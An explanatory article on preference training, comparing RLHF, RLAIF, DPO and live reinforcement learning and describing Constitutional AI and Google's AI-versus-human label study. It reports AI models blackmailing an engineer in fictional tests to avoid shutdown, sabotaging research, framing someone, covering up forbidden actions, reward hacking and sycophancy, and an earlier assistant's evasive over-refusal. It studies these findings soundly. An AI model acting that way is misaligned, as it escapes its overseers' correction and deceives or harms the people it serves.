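# AI feedback, direct preference optimisation and live reinforcement learning on users: three alternatives to human-labelled feedback

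## How preference training works and what each alternative changes

Preference training is the stage in building a chatbot or coding assistant at which developers collect judgements about which answers are better and adjust a language model to give more answers like those. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid people make the judgements. At least three alternatives modify this process. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model makes the judgements. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the reinforcement learning with a simpler training rule that accepts judgements from any source. In live reinforcement learning (live RL), a company can train its model on users' reactions within hours.

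### From predicting text to answering questions

Pretraining uses an enormous amount of writing to teach a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word. The resulting model holds a great deal of knowledge but has not been trained to answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, after pretraining alone, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, internet gambling rules and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training the same model further, named Bush, gave the dates of his presidency and stopped.

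Most later work starts from OpenAI's recipe. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. The first ChatGPT used the same methods with small changes in data collection. In the first step, contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, about 13,000 prompts in all, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them by the same next-word rule as before. This teaches the format (a request comes in, an answer goes out), but an example answer doesn't show what to avoid or which of two decent answers is better. Good examples are also slow to write. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, so in the next step they only choose between answers.

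### Turning comparisons into a score

A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label marking the better one. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the rankings produced hundreds of thousands of pairs.

Those pairs train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer swapped so that it puts out a single number for an answer instead of more text. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a labeller prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

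$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the formula gives an 88 per cent chance that a labeller picks A. Equal scores give 50 per cent. Scores of 103 and 101 also give 88 per cent, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

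For each pair, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.13 if the labeller picked A and 2.13 if the labeller picked B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty over all pairs. When labellers disagree about the same pair, their choices push the difference between the two scores in opposite directions, and it settles near the value where the predicted probability matches the share of labellers who chose each response.

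Scoring each answer with a single number is a strong assumption, because such scores cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A). Majority voting can produce such a circle even when each voter's own ranking is consistent. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this limit as the motive for methods that treat preference as a game between answers. Lambert considers Bradley-Terry an approximation that often works well, and it remains the standard choice.

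### Training against the score

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model in training is now the policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible answer. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. InstructGPT went through this with 31,144 customer prompts and no new human labels. People influence the step only through the reward model, and the policy maximises

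$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this step. The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy's probabilities from moving away from the reference model's. It takes the logarithm of how much more likely each answer is under the policy than under the reference model, averaged over the answers the policy now writes. An answer that has become 100 times more likely has a log ratio of 4.6, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 it needs 0.46 points of extra reward to offset the penalty. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

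The KL penalty is there because the reward model only estimates what labellers would choose, based on a limited sample. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, researchers trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and varied the strength of the penalty. One post came from a 28-year-old man who wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. A policy optimised too strongly for the reward model's score began its summary with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Past a certain point, labellers judged the summaries to be worse as the reward model's score rose.

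A policy can also go wrong by learning what labellers actually prefer. In the same project, labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models' summaries drifted to the maximum length allowed. People preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time, but only 65 per cent after controlling for length. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labellers whose instructions stressed accuracy favoured sentences copied whole from the source, and after 60,000 labels the model had learned to copy. Improving the reward model would not fix this, because it already predicted the labellers' preferences correctly. The KL penalty only limits how far the policy can take such a habit.

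The age of the data matters too. On-policy data are answers produced by the current version of the policy, while off-policy data come from older versions or other models. Lambert notes that for preference pairs, practitioners use "on-policy" more loosely to include answers from the same family of models. Reinforcement learning uses fresh answers, but the reward model it relies on was trained on labels for older ones. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons covered answers from models trained only by imitation. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score text less and less like anything a person labelled, which is probably why it fails to penalise prose like the gymnastics summary. The remedy is to collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers and retrain the reward model, which depends on getting labels quickly.

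### The weak points of paid comparisons

Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time when comparing them with those of an original GPT-3 model of the same size. They also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. The reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The complaints about the method concern its use of human labellers.

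Human preference labels are expensive. Lambert estimates that one costs a dollar or more in 2026, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. The InstructGPT team used about 40 contractors and, to limit costs, collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons.

Human-labelled data is also slow to collect. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, worth around $500,000, as six weeks of weekly batches. Buyers have to book specialists in mathematics or code weeks ahead. They expect to discard more of the early batches, while they and the supplier work out what the instructions mean, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Data that does not fit straight into the training pipeline tends to become outdated.

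Labellers also disagree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed 72.6 per cent of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent. If all comparisons were equally hard and labellers erred independently, 72.6 per cent agreement would mean that each labeller picks the majority's answer about 84 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement is noise. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the paper behind OpenAI's summarising work, reports that labellers agreed 72 per cent of the time, and that taking the majority of three raised their agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons with one another agreed about 95 per cent of the time. Taking more care therefore makes labels less noisy, but it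 costs at least three times as much, and discussion may produce agreement by wearing down real differences of taste.

Finally, the labellers are not the users. InstructGPT's contractors had to infer from a prompt what a stranger wanted, without seeing how the answer would be used. Of the nineteen who answered a demographic survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and about three quarters were under 35. During training, OpenAI also instructed them to rank helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues say that the model learned the preferences of this group under these instructions, not "human values" in general. When they trained reward models on some labellers and tested them on the rest, accuracy in predicting preferences fell only from 72.4 per cent for the training group to 69.6 per cent for the others. This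 suggests that the reward models generalise to other contractors from the same pool, but it is little evidence that they generalise to the public.

People judging answers to someone else's prompt have less reason to reward flattery, which is an advantage over asking the user. Lambert records an open question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers. The worry is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

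### What each alternative changes

RLAIF replaces the contractors with an AI judge, a language model instructed to compare or score answers. The rest of the process can stay the same. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Noise averages out over many labels, but a shared bias does not. This is only a rule of thumb, though, and the human labellers who rewarded copying and length were also biased.

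DPO changes how training uses the judgements. It trains the policy directly on preference pairs with a classification loss, so it needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. The judgements may come from people, models or users.

Live RL changes where the judgements come from and how soon they affect the model. The people who write the prompts also supply the reward through their reactions to the current policy, and the updated policy is back in front of users within hours. Using customers' prompts is not new, since customers had already written 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data.

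| Method | Who judges | How judgements train the policy | Where and when the data arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Paid people | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Collected prompts; labels take weeks |
| RLAIF | An AI judge | As in RLHF | Collected prompts; labels come as fast as the judge runs |
| DPO | People, models or users | Directly, through a loss on preference pairs | Usually a stored set of pairs |
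| Live RL | Users, by what they do | Reinforcement learning on a reward computed from their reactions | Real use of the current policy; reactions return within hours |

Because each method changes a different part of preference training, developers can combine them, and often do. Tülu 3's developers, for example, had a language model rate answers, including some from the model they were training, then turned the ratings into preference pairs and trained on those with DPO. This changes both the source of the judgements and how they are used, but the data still comes from the laboratory rather than from live users. Training this way uses AI feedback without reinforcement learning, so strictly speaking it is not RLAIF. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with this combination.

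### Live RL and batch training on user signals

Much training on users is done in batches rather than live. In this batch training, the developer collects user signals from past use, trains the model on them offline and releases the result as an update. A user signal is anything a user does that a developer reads as a judgement of an answer, such as a thumbs-up, an accepted edit or a complaint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains on the messages users sent after an answer in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) also uses logs of a task, an answer and the user's next message, but cautions that the message may not be a reliable basis for a lasting change. Some companies that show users a thumbs-up button, or two answers side by side, use the clicks only to evaluate models, not to train them.

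*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of preferences collected before training, from online RLHF, which collects more during training. Contractors can supply these extra preferences, so "online" in this sense does not necessarily mean that users are involved.

Live RL trains a model on how users respond to its outputs. The clearest example is the code-editor company Cursor, which reports in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) that it releases a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains why frequent releases are needed for the company's code-completion model. The algorithm uses the model's outputs to calculate how to adjust the policy, and this calculation is valid only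 for outputs from the current policy. After each update, Cursor has to deploy the new version and collect new data from its users.

When developers train on a fixed batch of logged data, they can spend weeks filtering it and testing the resulting model, but that model learns from answers an older model gave. Live RL uses fresh data, but each update changes the answers users see and therefore the signals they send back, so a bad habit that happens to please people can earn more reward the same day. Cursor tests each version before release, but it has only hours, rather than weeks, to notice such a habit.

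## Constitutional AI: a model judges harm in place of people

The term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to decline harmful requests without asking anyone which answers were harmful. People wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a language model applied them to hundreds of thousands of answers.

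Bai and colleagues developed Constitutional AI in response to the evasiveness of an earlier Anthropic assistant. Crowdworkers had compared that assistant's answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness, and when judging harmlessness they rewarded evasive answers. The assistant learned to refuse controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that explained why it declined a request. They also wanted to be able to change the standard for harmlessness without collecting new labels each time.

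### Stage one: criticise, revise, imitate

The process starts with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so the model will help with almost anything. When given one of the paper's sample prompts, about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model recommended going when the store is busy and taking small things such as candy, gum and batteries.

The researchers then added a request for the model to criticise its own answer, followed by a request to rewrite it. Each pair of requests is one principle. They wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, and drew one at random for each round. In the grocery case, the model said in its first critique that the answer gave practical advice on committing a crime. In its first revision, it called stealing unethical and illegal, and suggested assistance programmes and food banks.

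Three more rounds changed little. The model called the answer "perfect" in its second critique and asked for stronger discouragement in its third. In the fourth, it said that talk of illegality might be too much for young children, although the conversation mentions no children. One of the 16 principles covers whether an answer suits children, and it was presumably the one drawn at random for that round. The model then removed the point that theft is illegal from its last revision.

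This was fairly typical. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Small models revised better when they wrote a critique first, while large models did about as well when asked directly for a rewrite. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, which is a weak reason given how often the critiques were wrong.

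At full scale, the researchers used 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them and a language model produced the rest. The answer to each prompt went through four rounds of revision. The team then trained a fresh pretrained model to imitate the revisions from all four rounds, along with the helpful model's answers to 135,296 other requests to preserve helpfulness. They aimed to get the model's answers roughly right before reinforcement learning, so that the second stage would need less trial and error.

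### Stage two: probabilities become labels

The model from stage one now writes two answers to each harmful prompt. In the basic version, the AI judge is a pretrained model. Its prompt contains the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and a principle drawn from a second set of 16. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers take the probabilities the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as the next word and rescale them to add up to one.

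Suppose that for the grocery question, answer A refuses and mentions food banks, while answer B refuses but lets slip a tip about busy hours. If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.45 and "B" 0.15, the rescaled figures are 0.75 and 0.25. This is a soft label. A hard label would record only that A won. With a soft label $p$ for answer A, the reward model's penalty becomes a weighted average of the penalties for the two possible choices:

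$$-\,p\,\log \sigma(r_A - r_B)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

The penalty is smallest when the gap between the scores equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.1 points for a label of 0.75. With a hard label, the penalty keeps falling as the gap widens. Soft labels gave much better results. Bai and colleagues suspect this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it rated 75 per cent likely to be better were better about 75 per cent of the time.

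The remaining steps follow RLHF. A reward model learned from one AI-labelled comparison for each of the 182,831 harmful prompts, and reinforcement learning then used about 1.28 million prompts, mostly machine-written. When asked the grocery question, a model trained this way answered that stealing is never okay and can seriously harm employees and other customers. It suggested assistance programmes, a job or help from loved ones, and ended with "I'm here to support you however I can." An RLHF model trained on human labels for harm answered the same question with "I'm sorry. I won't respond".

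People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers' comparisons had trained the helpful model that wrote the first answers, and in stage two, 135,296 such comparisons made up 43 per cent of the reward model's data. People also wrote the worked examples in the judge's prompt. Bai and colleagues expected that a model could learn helpfulness without human labels too, but left that for later work.

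### Reasoning before the judgement

In a second version, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The team used the helpful RLHF model as the judge because it wrote better reasoning than a pretrained model. On 438 test comparisons for which the researchers already had an answer, reasoning first made the larger models significantly more accurate. Averaging over five separate samples of reasoning raised accuracy slightly further.

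It also pushed the soft labels too close to zero or one. An argument usually ends by naming the better answer, and a judge that has just written "option A is best" will give "A" a probability close to one, even when the two answers are close in quality. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, replacing anything above 60 per cent with 60 and anything below 40 with 40. By the formula above, a label of 99 per cent trains the reward model towards a gap of 4.6 points between the two answers, while a label of 60 per cent trains it towards a gap of only 0.4. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses, probably because large differences in reward easily outweigh the KL penalty. Clamping at 20 and 80 per cent helped slightly, and clamping at 40 and 60 helped more.

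Clamping removes nearly all the information in the label about the judge's confidence, so obvious and marginal cases get similar labels. The finished chatbot seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version whose judge did not reason.

### How the models rated against RLHF

Crowdworkers compared the models by holding conversations in which two models answered at every turn and picking the better answer. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models. The researchers converted the comparisons into Elo ratings, a scale from chess that uses the Bradley-Terry formula with different units.

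Models trained on AI labels for harm were significantly less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm, and they were also less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. The model trained with stage one alone was less helpful than either kind of RLHF model, and more harmful than the one trained on human labels for harm.

The test did not compare AI and human judges on equal terms, though. The human-labelled model was trained on labels collected when Anthropic's instructions to crowdworkers did not discourage evasion, but it was rated by workers told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Its harmlessness rating even fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this was because the model was becoming more evasive. Reinforcement learning also began from the stage-one model for the AI-labelled model, but from a plain pretrained model for the human-labelled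 one. The result is good evidence that a page of principles can stand in for a very large set of human labels, but much weaker evidence that a model judges harm better than people do.

A second measure avoids the change of instructions. In earlier work, crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful answers from a single model and then rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers trained a model to predict those ratings. On 64 held-out prompts, with 256 answers to each, predicted harm fell steadily during training for the models trained on AI labels and on human labels, but rose for the model trained only to be helpful. Bai and colleagues caution that different workers may use the scale differently.

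Training for too long led to reward hacking. The models became harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea, then assured the questioner of their own worth and offered to listen. The offer of support at the end of the grocery answer seems to be a milder case of the same problem. The researchers rewrote some principles, for example to instruct the judge to avoid answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". This seemed to help, although they judged the improvement by reading samples and did not measure it.

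### A written standard still needs a reader

The main advantage of written principles is that they are easier to correct than labels. Crowdworkers' labels had rewarded evasive answers, and fixing that would have meant collecting the comparisons again. When the AI judge rewarded preachy answers, the researchers edited a few sentences of the principles and ran the judge again. People can also read the principles directly, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and work out what standard they imply.

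Sixteen principles of a sentence or two each contain very little information. One is to choose the response closest to what someone like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say, and the judge has to fill in the rest from its training. The main objection to the method is that it still depends on human judgement, which now comes from the people who wrote the principles, the developers who pick the judge, and the countless people whose writing the judge learned from. The judge and the policy are also often closely related models, so they may miss the same kinds of harm, and no label will count against a harm that both miss. Drawing principles at random evens out quirks of wording, but it doesn't correct assumptions that the judge applies to all 16.

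Bai and colleagues reply that they never aimed to remove people, only to make a smaller amount of human oversight more effective. They describe their principles as ad hoc and want a larger group of stakeholders to redevelop them. Human labellers also bring standards of their own, as the evasive assistant had shown. Another reply, that the judge can write out its reasoning for people to check, is less convincing. In stage one, inaccurate critiques regularly preceded good revisions, so the written reasoning was a poor guide to what had improved the answer. Bai and colleagues also concede that cheap labels make it easier to release systems that people have hardly observed. None of these replies addresses harms that the judge fails to recognise, and Anthropic later encountered one.

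### The constitution of January 2026

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude struggled to apply those instructions to situations they did not cover. The replacement, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), applies to the general-access Claude models but not fully to some specialised ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes the change as a move away from a simple list. Much of the new text explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps a few absolute rules, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

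The constitution is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic was already using something like it in training before publishing it. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new constitution*, reports that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values, and that Anthropic's Amanda Askell then confirmed that the company trained on it.

Both halves of the 2022 method are still used in some form. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to create synthetic training data and to rank responses. *Scaling Laws*, an interview with Askell (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), covers its use in both supervised and reinforcement learning. A longer constitution leaves the judge fewer gaps to fill, but gives it more to interpret and more passages to weigh against one another.

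### Training on the reasons

The blind spot appeared in Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly blame gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own and had tools such as email.

Kutasov and colleagues first generated dilemmas resembling the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant behaved well. When a prompted AI judge selected those answers, the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Selecting them with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse. They believe that this reward model, like Claude itself, was poorly calibrated about proper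 behaviour in such situations. If so, the reward model and Claude shared a blind spot of the kind described in the objection.

Answers that included reasons worked much better. The team told the model to think about its ethical commitments while writing the answers, then deleted that instruction before training on the answers. An even more efficient dataset reversed the roles, so that a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice.

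| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (pieces of words) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

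To make the advice data, the team divided the constitution into sections. Claude drafted and improved a scenario, wrote an answer, and then rewrote the answer using the relevant section. This last step is essentially the critique and revision method of 2022, with a passage of explanation in place of a one-line principle. It mattered more than the other steps the team tested, and without it misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

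People still chose the model that did the writing, and they chose Claude Sonnet 4 because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they were trying to remove. A developer can therefore screen a judge for a known fault, but only after somebody has found the fault by other means.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on machine-written documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment with smaller models, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, the training did not fully carry over, as models, including Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

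The main doubt about such training is now whether it works outside the cases it covers. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic has used the newer techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5. Even so, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. The advice data produced good results on the tests its makers had, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that those tests cannot rule out harmful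 behaviour elsewhere.

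## Google's head-to-head test of AI labels and human labels

Constitutional AI did not settle whether AI labels are as good as human ones, because its two kinds of model differed in more than their labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared the labels more directly. They trained small models on the same pairs of answers, in nearly the same way, using either AI or human labels. Human raters liked the resulting models about equally for summaries and helpful conversation, and rated the model trained on AI labels as less harmful.

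### The same answers with two sets of labels

The researchers chose three tasks that already had human comparisons. For summarising, they used Reddit posts and about 92,000 comparisons from OpenAI's earlier project. For helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, they used two Anthropic datasets, each with more than 40,000 training comparisons of chatbot replies. An AI judge then labelled the same pairs.

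The judge was PaLM 2 Large, from Google's main family of language models at the time, and the policies and reward models were PaLM 2 Extra-Small. For summaries, the judge's prompt defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, then gave the post and two summaries numbered 1 and 2. The judge wrote a short explanation of which summary was better. The researchers added this explanation to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=", and derived a soft label from the judge's probabilities for "1" and "2", as in Constitutional AI.

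The order of the summaries affected the judge's choice. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, the Large judge picked the same position both times in 18 per cent of cases, nearly always the first. The Extra-Small model did so in 56 per cent, nearly always picking the second. The researchers therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. If a judge prefers a summary with probability 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label is 0.6. If the judge responds only to position, giving 0.9 and then 0.1, the label is 0.5, which trains the reward model to score the two summaries equally.

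After reinforcement learning, human raters ranked answers from the different policies without knowing any labels. Three people judged each of about 2,000 sets of answers. For harmless dialogue, they marked each reply as harmful or harmless instead of ranking them, because many pairs were equally safe. The baseline in each task was the small model before reinforcement learning. Raters often favour longer answers, so the researchers also estimated the results for answers of equal length.

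| Human raters' verdict | Raw result | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels beat the baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels beat the baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI labels beat the baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human labels beat the baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI labels beat human labels | 52% | 50% |
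| Harmless replies: baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless replies: human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless replies: AI labels | 88% | 91% |

Greater length explains about half of the improvement in summaries. Both trained policies wrote summaries of just over 160 characters on average, compared with 132 for the baseline. Since training with either kind of label made summaries longer, the comparison between the labels still holds. The harmlessness result is harder to interpret, because a model that refused every request would score 100 per cent.

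The researchers also noticed some differences when they read the summaries. Those from the human-labelled policy sometimes included plausible but invented details, such as an author's age. The AI-labelled policy's summaries sometimes had run-on sentences or ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post had asked nothing similar. One of them mentioned a gaming PC costing 7,000kr, when the person had bought a computer for 5,000kr and a monitor for about 2,000kr. Raters scored 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and found no significant difference between the two policies.

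The equal results are a little surprising, because reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices. For helpful dialogue, they correctly predicted 67.8 per cent of held-out human labels, compared with 76.0 per cent for those trained on human labels. Part of this gap is expected, since the human training labels and the test labels came from the same source. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to how good a policy it will produce. Training the summary reward model on both sets of labels did not improve on training with human labels alone.

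### How good the judge has to be

On summaries, the Large judge agreed with the human label 78.0 per cent of the time, the Small model 73.8 per cent and the Extra-Small model 62.7 per cent. Lee and colleagues compare the Large judge's figure with the 73 to 77 per cent agreement among people in OpenAI's project. The comparison favours the judge, because they tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident, while the human figure covers the whole dataset.

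When the much weaker Extra-Small model labelled the summaries, raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68 per cent of the time, not significantly less than the 71 per cent for the Large judge. After adjusting for length, both figures were 59 per cent. Averaging over the two orders of the summaries probably helped, since it turned many of the small judge's position-driven choices into labels near 0.5, which have little effect on the reward model. Scattered errors also cancel out over tens of thousands of pairs. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, also proposed weak models as cheap judges and found that the judge's size made little difference.

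More accurate AI labels can still produce a better policy. In another test, Lee and colleagues labelled summaries using two prompts, and the resulting labels matched human preferences 76.1 and 78.0 per cent of the time. Raters preferred the policy trained on the more accurate labels 59 per cent of the time, or 55 per cent after adjusting for length. That is a large effect for a difference of about two percentage points in accuracy, but it comes from a single pair of policies.

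### Direct RLAIF: scoring answers during training

As the policy changes during training, a reward model built on its earlier answers becomes less reliable, which Lee and colleagues call staleness. Direct RLAIF avoids this by doing without a reward model. The policy writes an answer, and the judge rates it from 1 to 10 on the spot. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each:

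$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the judge gives a summary a 20 per cent chance of a 6, 50 per cent of a 7 and 30 per cent of an 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. The researchers then rescale scores to run from −1 to 1 and use them as the reward. The judge's standards come from general training rather than from a sample of the policy's early answers, which could go out of date.

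With the Extra-Small model as judge, raters preferred direct RLAIF's summaries to the baseline's 74 per cent of the time. They preferred them to summaries from the policy whose reward model was trained on the same judge's labels 60 per cent of the time, or 56 per cent after adjusting for length. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, and the trained policy still beat the baseline 66 per cent of the time. A model can therefore improve by learning from its own ratings, presumably because it is more reliable at rating answers than at writing good ones.

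The drawback is that the judge has to run throughout training. Eight passes over about 117,000 posts, with one summary per post each time, would need more than 900,000 ratings, so the researchers used their smallest model. Removing the reward model also doesn't correct the judge's errors, and the policy now trains directly on ratings that contain them.

### The bill for 100,000 comparisons

Lee and colleagues put the price of a human label at $0.67. They based this on Google Cloud's labelling service, which charged about $0.11 for every 50 words, and an average of 304 words for a post and two summaries. For AI labels, they used GPT-4's prices in 2023, although PaLM 2 had done the actual work. Each comparison took 830 tokens of prompt and 61 tokens of explanation, and they ran it in both orders:

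$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1{,}000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1{,}000}\right) \approx \$0.057$$

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page now lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for one of the strongest public models. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists lower prices for smaller models and a 50% discount on batch work that can wait. The bills for the same token counts are as follows.

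| Labeller | One comparison | 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | $0.67 | $67,000 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | $0.057 | $5,700 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.018 | $1,800 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, in batches | $0.0045 | $450 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, in batches | $0.0011 | $110 |

Human labels have not become cheaper. Lambert estimates that each one costs a dollar or more in 2026, so 100,000 would cost at least $100,000. But the cost of AI labels depends heavily on how much the judge writes. If Fable 5.2 reasoned for 1,000 tokens before each choice instead of 61, its cost would rise to about $9,300.

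Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of training human labellers, hiring experts and setting up the AI judge. To set up the judge, they tried 11 prompts for summaries and measured how often the judge's choices under each one matched human labels, using 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs per task. The results would have been hard to guess, since asking for an explanation usually helped but adding eight worked examples to the summary prompt cut agreement from 77.4 to 69.8 per cent. At $0.67 each, the human labels for checking one task's prompts would cost between $2,000 and $2,700, more than labelling all 100,000 comparisons with Fable 5.2.

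The estimate also treats every label as a separate piece of information, although a judge can make the same mistake throughout.

### Why more AI labels don't cancel the judge's errors

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

$$\text{judge's score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

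Averaging labels removes noise but not bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Reinforcement learning raises the total score, so it will make answers longer or more flattering if that is easier than making them better.

Asking the same judge repeatedly does little to help. Lee and colleagues collected 16 explanations and verdicts for each pair and averaged the verdicts, but agreement with people fell from 78.0 per cent to between 72.8 and 76.2 per cent. They suspect that the randomness needed to get different explanations also made the explanations worse. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran one small judge repeatedly on a deliberately difficult set of comparisons and took majority votes. A single run was right 46.3 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of five runs was right 48.2 per cent of the time.

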